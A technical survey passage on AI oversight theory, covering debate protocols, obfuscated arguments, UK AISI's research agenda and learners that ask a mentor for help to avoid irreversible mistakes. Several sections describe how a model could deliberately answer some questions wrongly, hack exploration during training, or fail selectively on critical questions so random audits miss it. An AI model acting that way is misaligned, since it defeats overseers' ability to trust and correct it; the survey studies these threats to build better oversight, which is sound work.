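A student can improve on its teacher only if it cannot copy the teacher's errors, or is slow to do so. This condition may not hold when the teacher is human, because large language models learn from human text and may easily predict a rater's mistakes. The students in the 2023 experiments had not been pretrained on small models' errors in this way. Burns and colleagues warned that this difference could make their results too optimistic, as could the pretraining text, which already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks.

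The theorems also don't cover a student that makes errors deliberately. In all of them, the student's errors result from its features, the labels and the length of training. A model with its own goals could follow the labels on most questions and deliberately answer a few wrongly. It would then no longer be the closest function in its class to the teacher, so the proof that disagreement with the teacher means improvement would fail.

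Suppose a teacher is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two students each agree with it on 95% of them. If the first student disagrees with the teacher only where the teacher is wrong, and the second only where the teacher is right, the first scores 85% and the second 75%. Counting agreements with the teacher cannot distinguish them. One correct label on a question where the students disagree would show which is better, but the method is meant for questions that people may not be able to label correctly.

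## Debate: judging work that is too long to check

Someone who cannot tell whether a long piece of work is right can often still check a single step. In a debate, a second AI system's job is to find the step to check. The human then only has to label small pieces of the task correctly, whereas a weak supervisor who labels finished answers has to judge the whole.

The idea of debate comes from interactive proofs, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes as a conversation between a weak verifier and a powerful prover that the verifier does not trust. If a statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier, and if it is false, every prover fails with high probability. Shamir (1992) proved that a fast verifier can check in this way the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the question,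 however long it takes. But the proof needs an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgement, which a computation can only consult as an oracle, and Shamir's theorem is false in general for computations that consult an oracle. Debate gets round this problem by adding a second prover with the opposite interest.

### Narrowing a dispute by halves

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One player's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question.

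Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. Every number is 5, so the true total is 5,120, but Alice says 5,127. In each round, Alice must split the numbers her claim covers into two halves and give a total for each, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to her claim. She might say 2,560 for the first half and 2,567 for the second. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong, so Bob picks a wrong half and Alice has to split that one. After ten rounds, only one number is in dispute, which Alice says is 12. The judge looks it up, finds a 5 and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

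The same method settles any problem in PSPACE. A computation with S bits of memory can run for at most 2^S steps before it repeats itself. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through and at the end, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. They repeat this on that half, and after about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If both play optimally, the debater with the right answer wins. A judge who sees one answer and its supporting evidence, but hears no opponent, can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

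However, Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can add 1,024 numbers himself, but not 2^100. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the second program had to commit to one false digit in advance, the true digit beat every possible false digit for 88.9% of the images. Without that rule, the figure was 74.4%.

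### Debaters with limited time

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for protocols in which an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob picks a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work is of order T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of Alice and Bob that cannot communicate, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to stay consistent.

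People do not always give the same answer, so another protocol treats each human judgement as random. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and estimates a 75% probability that a person would find it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore needs a number K such that if every probability moves by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by less than K points. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements. K can be as large as order T, in which case the protocol does not reduce the number of judgements. The constants are also large. With K = 1, the protocol as written in the paper draws about 20 million judgements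 on the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but does not give a realistic estimate for an actual debate.

Both protocols require an argument that a person with enough time could check in full, and Alice has to write all of it out.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the halving example, Alice spells out only the disputed part of her argument, which is much less work. But this kind of debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, a weakness that had turned up in experiments and that Beth Barnes described in 2020. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into subclaims, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

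Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice says that x is prime. A quick test shows Bob that she is wrong. She then divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into 100 intervals and makes a subclaim about each one, that it contains no factor of x. One of these subclaims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to find it, and nobody has published a fast way to do that for large numbers. He has to guess, so he will probably pick a true subclaim and lose.

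Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, changes Bob's task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob states how likely each answer is, and Alice earns more if his estimate favours hers.
2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims, and Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
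3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low. She gains if his new probabilities contradict it in that direction, and loses if they contradict it in the other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. After d levels, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob no longer needs to find the false interval. He can say that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with his view that x is not prime and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice cannot find the false one either, so she probably picks a true one, and Bob's probability for it is off by only one percentage point. If she uses the same trick again, the error falls to 0.01%, so she gains almost nothing.

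The general proof uses online learning. Bob adjusts his probabilities wherever Alice's strategy would expose an error in them, and the convergence rate limits how much work he needs to do.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every subclaim, so the guarantee for an honest Alice requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Overturning it takes mistakes about 17 of those 66. If the 17 are picked at random, the answer about each of the 66 papers is wrong with probability 17/66, or about 26%, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 66/17 ≈ 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake overturns it and ρ is 50.

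The main theorem also assumes that Alice has a strategy that answers every subclaim correctly. If this assumption and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of all questions correctly at equilibrium. With ρ = 4, d = 4 and ε = 1%, she answers more than 95% of questions correctly, but the assumption and stability may each fail on at most 1 question in 102,400.

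Bob needs at most on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² steps, where n is the length of the question and η = ε/ρ^(d+1), and he may consult Alice's strategy at each step. With q = 9 subclaims per level, the factor 2^(3q)/η² alone is about 10^18. This is only an upper bound, so a trained Bob might need far fewer steps, but the theorem is meant for a small, fixed q because 2^(3q) grows exponentially.

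If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol tends to reject it. Bob can still defeat false claims, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that the 2026 version corrects.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a random choice. At each level, Alice says whether each subclaim is true or false. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Bob points this out and Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on how the subclaims support the conclusion. In the example, he picks one of the 66 papers that Alice counts as support. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those papers don't support it, so he picks one of them with probability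 at least 17/66, or about 26%.

In general, when a claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate over d levels exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows how many debates are needed to expose a wrong answer, up to a constant factor, when an argument has four levels of the same kind.

| What the conclusion needs at each level | ρ | Debates needed, ρ⁴ | Claims at the bottom level |
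|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 subclaims, of which 66 are true | 3.9 | 227 | 96 million |
| A majority of 99 subclaims, of which 50 are true | 50 | 6.25 million | 96 million |
| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 96 million | 96 million |

In the first row, 680 debates with one human judgement each will together catch a wrong answer with 95% probability. In the last row, debate is no better than checking everything. Debate is also no better than checking all 1,024 numbers if Bob cannot tell which half is wrong, because both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 and ρ^10 is 1,024.

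The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question, not just on average over questions as in prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times, counting Bob's predictions of what people would say. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how human judgement works instead of treating it as a black box. The new protocol still requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims.

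### How little the judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge has to read, rather than the number of human judgements. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob writes the address of one that he disputes. The judge reads the address, the disputed result and its two inputs. For s operations this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

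The judge must read at least log₂ n bits for any function that depends on all n bits of its input, so the method is nearly optimal when s is not much larger than n. The paper also proves that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits can decide every problem in PSPACE, and essentially no others. These results again assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They also count only the bits the judge reads, and a single bit can stand for a human judgement that takes hours.

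### Proofs with a single prover

Debate requires two systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, and show that one prover is sometimes enough. Other researchers had proved that it cannot always be, because when an answer depends on many human judgements all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

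Suppose instead that the answer stays the same no matter which share ε of the judgements changes. To change the answer, a prover must then misreport more than that share, so the verifier can catch it with random checks. The prover must first commit to its whole record, or it could alter the record after learning which entries the verifier will check. The version that needs the fewest human judgements uses on the order of 1/ε, or about 100 for ε = 1% if constants are left out. It is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

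For a different class of problems, one query is enough, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree. A database can be put into this form, but it would be a strong assumption that people's answers follow such a polynomial. For human judgement, Chen and colleagues therefore rely on much the same condition as the recent debate protocols, which is that no conclusion may depend on a few judgements.

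### From a protocol to a trained system

Developers use a debate protocol to decide which debater to reward. The theorems describe debaters that already play well, so they apply to a trained system only if it has learned to play that well.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters could learn to play. The debaters do not know how the judge reacts to arguments. After each round they see the verdict, but never the true answer. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and Alice can choose between two arguments. One always leads the judge to the right answer. With the other, the verdict depends on how her opponent, Bob, replies. Alice keeps the same answer and argument as long as she wins.

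The outcome depends on Bob's objective. In the worst case, Alice has an argument he cannot refute, and he loses every round whatever he does. If he wants to minimise worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including always agreeing with Alice. If he always agrees, she has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weaker argument, in which case she repeats the mistake forever. If Bob instead minimises his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided, he always contradicts her, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

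Even with regret as the objective, debaters sometimes do better by cooperating than by opposing each other. In another of the paper's examples, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge are wrong at most once.

Wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes when the debaters cooperate. Let d now be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomising when the judge is perfect. Lechner and colleagues proved that k wrong verdicts can force on the order of k · d mistakes. An ordinary online learner that sees k wrong labels makes about k mistakes plus a term of order √(kd) + d. Ignoring constants, if k = 1,000 and d = 10, this comes to about 10,000 mistakes for the debaters and 1,110 for the ordinary learner.

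*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings come from settings in which the judge could not see the reference material. Debate may help less when the judge has all the material but cannot follow the reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs and found that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges do so. This is a problem for Irving and colleagues' suggestion that AI judges could save human time.

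### Failures that a model could choose

The alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out a research agenda in 2025 that uses debate as its main example. To argue that debate training has produced a trustworthy system, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers.
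- The system will behave similarly once people use it.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

The protocols above address only the second claim. The first claim can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them. Learning theory does little to rule this out, because its guarantees of reaching a near-optimal solution mostly cover convex problems, and training a neural network is a non-convex problem.

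The fourth claim is difficult because guarantees from learning theory usually allow a failure rate ε and treat the failures as randomly spread across questions, but a capable model might fail selectively. Suppose a system gives a million answers, 100 of them on critical matters, and ε is 0.1%. If failures are random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the critical answers is wrong. A system that failed selectively could get all 100 wrong and everything else right. Its error rate would be 0.01%, well below ε, and an audit of 1,000 random answers would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

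As one remedy, the agenda suggests averaging over many outputs, so that nobody acts on a single response. Averaging doesn't help if all the outputs contain the same deliberate error, and a low average error rate is not enough where a single error could be catastrophic.

The institute also runs a funding programme, the Alignment Project, which turns these gaps into research questions. The questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* include:

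- Can theory detect whether training has settled in a merely local optimum, and is there a learning rate at which debaters are sure to converge to honesty?
- How can a system keep its error rate at ε after deployment, when the questions change?
- Can developers restrict what a system is able to do in the ε of cases where it fails?
- Can a system decline unsafe or uncertain questions while its overseer still learns enough from the rest?

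UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concentrates on the protocols. The problems it lists include the definition of stability and the large amount of computation the estimator needs. The 2026 papers have made progress on both, since the new definition repairs the main theorem and Li and colleagues' Bob only has to understand how an argument fits together. Researchers still do not know how to make unstable arguments stable, the way error correction makes unreliable computers reliable. They also have no general way to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. If 66 papers all rely on the same flawed dataset, a judge who misses the flaw in one will probably miss it in all of them.

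Another goal of the programme is a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate could return a system's best guess when nobody can establish the answer.

Human error raises the problem of chosen failures again, because a debater could steer the dispute towards questions that people reliably get wrong. The alignment team proposes assuming that people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions. A protocol would then check whether an opponent could reverse the outcome by choosing which questions people get wrong. If so, it would report that the answer is uncertain.

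## Mistakes that cannot be undone: learning when to ask for help

The earlier regret bound allowed 526 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. A bound like that is acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a surgical robot if any one of those mistakes could kill a patient.

Ordinary regret bounds assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Some assume a cap on the loss in each round, so that enough good rounds can make up for any bad one. Others assume that actions have no lasting effects, that the learner can always get back to where it was, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that sufficiently general algorithms with such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter. A trap is a situation that permanently lowers what the learner can achieve.

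A low average risk is also not enough. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the learner needs an average risk of about one in a million per step. The total risk has to approach zero, but ordinary regret bounds only guarantee this for the average loss.

A learner cannot reliably avoid irreversible mistakes by trial and error. In Kosoy's example, one action earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the learner doesn't know which is which, its first try may put it in that state. It needs outside information, and the obvious source is a person it can ask.

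### Answering only when certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a model, called KWIK, in which the learner may say "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure. An opponent may choose the items, much as in online learning.

Given N possible rules and error-free answers, the learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and predicts only when those rules all agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule, so it says this at most N − 1 times. In one of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times, although over a million groups could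 turn up.

Some classes do require N − 1 admissions of ignorance. In the earlier example of an unknown password of 20 binary digits, a learner that always predicts "no" makes one mistake and then knows the password, but a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) that about √(2N) admissions are enough for any class of N rules if the learner may make one mistake and sees the correct answer in every round. For a million rules, that is about 1,414 admissions.

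Even one mistake is too many if it can be fatal. Later models therefore allow mistakes, but the goal is for each one to carry little risk.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a learner that sees a situation x in each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that step, provided none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs over T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero as T grows.

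The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and the model assumes that these carry over to similar situations. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. Local generalisation means that, for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

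If L = 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that few questions can mean near-certain catastrophe. For any learner that asks in a vanishing share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner's chance of survival tends to zero. Their construction could look like this for a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1:

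1. Situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is completely safe, and a coin toss decides which.
2. The other action carries no risk at the edges of the section and a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is as much as local generalisation allows.
3. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, and at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The learner has to guess there, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000.
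4. Its chance of survival is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections matters because the learner could ask about every one if there were only 1,000. If there were a million, wrong actions would carry so little risk that a learner that always chose them would still survive at least 61% of the time.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The construction relies on a mentor who may follow any combination of safe actions, and no online learner can learn a class of policies that large. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online model. One sufficient condition is a finite limit on the number of mistakes an opponent can force. Another is a finite VC dimension, provided that the situations are drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated. Under either condition, the regret and the share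 of steps on which the learner asks for help both tend to zero.

The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The online learner proposes an action by drawing a candidate policy at random, in proportion to its weight.
2. The algorithm finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even this one is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
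3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks in a small random share of steps and uses these answers to update the weights.

The online learner limits how often the algorithm is wrong, and the threshold limits the harm each time. A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives bounds that are easy to apply. Suppose there are a million steps, two actions and one feature between 0 and 1, with L = 1. Suppose also that an opponent can force at most 10 mistakes when the learner sees every answer. If the algorithm asks at random in 10% of steps, it proposes at most 100 wrong actions on average. With a threshold of 0.0001, each wrong action adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk, so together they add at most 1 percentage point on average.

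The threshold adds at most about 20,000 questions. When the mentor confirms a proposed action, the situation is at least 0.0001 from every earlier one with the same answer, so this can happen only about 10,000 times per action. In total, the algorithm asks in about 12% of the steps.

Local generalisation is essential because, without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. The learner would then have to make no mistakes at all, which Plaut and colleagues show can be impossible even for a class with finite VC dimension.

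### Actions with lasting effects

In the 2024 model, the learner and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In the 2025 paper, each action can influence the next situation, the learner also receives an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 per step, and nobody resets the environment. Regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the learner's when both start from the same situation and act separately. A learner that falls into a trap therefore adds to its regret at every later step.

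Plaut and colleagues proved that this regret is at most T + 1 times the total risk from the earlier analysis. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation only slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next. In the worked example, these changes add up to at most 1%. Roughly speaking, the learner's path differs from the mentor's with probability at most 1%, and the learner can lose at most the whole reward when it does. The learner therefore loses at most about 1% of the reward available over the million steps.

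With n features, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The paper calls this rate "only barely sublinear" for large n. Ignoring constants, a learner with one feature asks for help in 3% of a million steps. With ten features it asks in 53%, and the share does not fall to 10% until 10^22 steps. The questions have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows exponentially with n. An initial dataset of the mentor's decisions could reduce the number of questions.

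### An advisor who knows what is safe

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning can outperform its human advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability in every state. If all actions are safe, an advisor who chooses at random is good enough.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the advisor.

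In Kosoy's two-action example, the learner has two hypotheses about which action is the trap. For each action, there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, so the learner delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice eliminates the wrong hypothesis, so the learner never has to ask again.

For a planning horizon of h steps, the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4) with high probability, and the total regret compared with the best possible policy is of order h^(3/4). Ignoring other factors, a horizon of 100 million steps gives 100 delegations and a loss of 1% of the reward. But the regret bound also includes a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses it is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 10^12 steps. The theorem also requires finitely many states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

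### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of finitely many states and hypotheses. Its agent assigns probabilities to a countable set of world-models, which must include the true one. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. This resembles pessimism about a fitted reward, except that the agent is uncertain about the whole environment.

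The agent defers to its mentor if the worst-case value is zero. It also draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's policy seems better under these models by more than a random margin. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

Their safety theorem covers events that the designers do not know how to describe, as long as a computer could recognise them within certain limits on time and memory. Take any such event that has never happened:

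1. One of the agent's world-models matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever.
2. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one before the event, so if β is close enough to 1, the model stays among those that the agent considers.
3. Any policy that causes the event immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

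If the model in step 1 has a prior probability of q, the probability that the agent causes the event without the mentor is at most (1 − β)/q. With q = 0.001, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, and limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 99.999%. The agent also avoids harmless and even beneficial new events, because the theorem applies to all new events alike. The agent's calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models, and there is no bound on how long it takes to become self-sufficient.

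### What the mentor has to provide

| Approach | What the mentor must know | How often the learner asks | What the learner needs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK | The correct answer to each question | At most N − 1 times for N rules | A class that contains the true rule |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | How to avoid every trap, and sometimes the best action | On the order of h^(1/4) times for a horizon of h steps | A finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth |
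| Pessimistic agent | How to avoid the catastrophe in question | With a probability that tends to zero, at an unknown rate | World-models and mentor-models that include the true ones |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | A safe action for each situation | On the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in T steps | A class that contains the mentor's policy, and a way to measure similarity |

All four approaches rely on the mentor's own safety or correctness. If a mentor's actions carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step, a learner with zero regret also has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

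Safety also depends on whether the mentor acts or only supervises. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same person would never take those actions by accident. Having a mentor choose the action may therefore be safer than having one only approve the learner's plans.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations. For this it needs exact distances to earlier situations, though it does not need to know L or the features themselves. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. In the worked example, the 1% limit on the total risk depends on the distance check working for all 100 wrong proposals. If the algorithm mistakes a new kind of situation for a familiar one even once, the resulting action could be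 fatal.

### When there is nobody to ask

Providing a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The system can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to be beneficial in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

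The algorithm does nothing in situations further than ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of steps. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until it observes that this is harmful. For a million steps and L = 1, the limit is 13.8, so no single action can lose more than about 14. The learner can tolerate such losses and learn from them. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero.

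No algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very far from the familiar one, because trying even once might be ruinous and never trying might forgo a reward at every step. The method also requires that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true for a car in motorway traffic.
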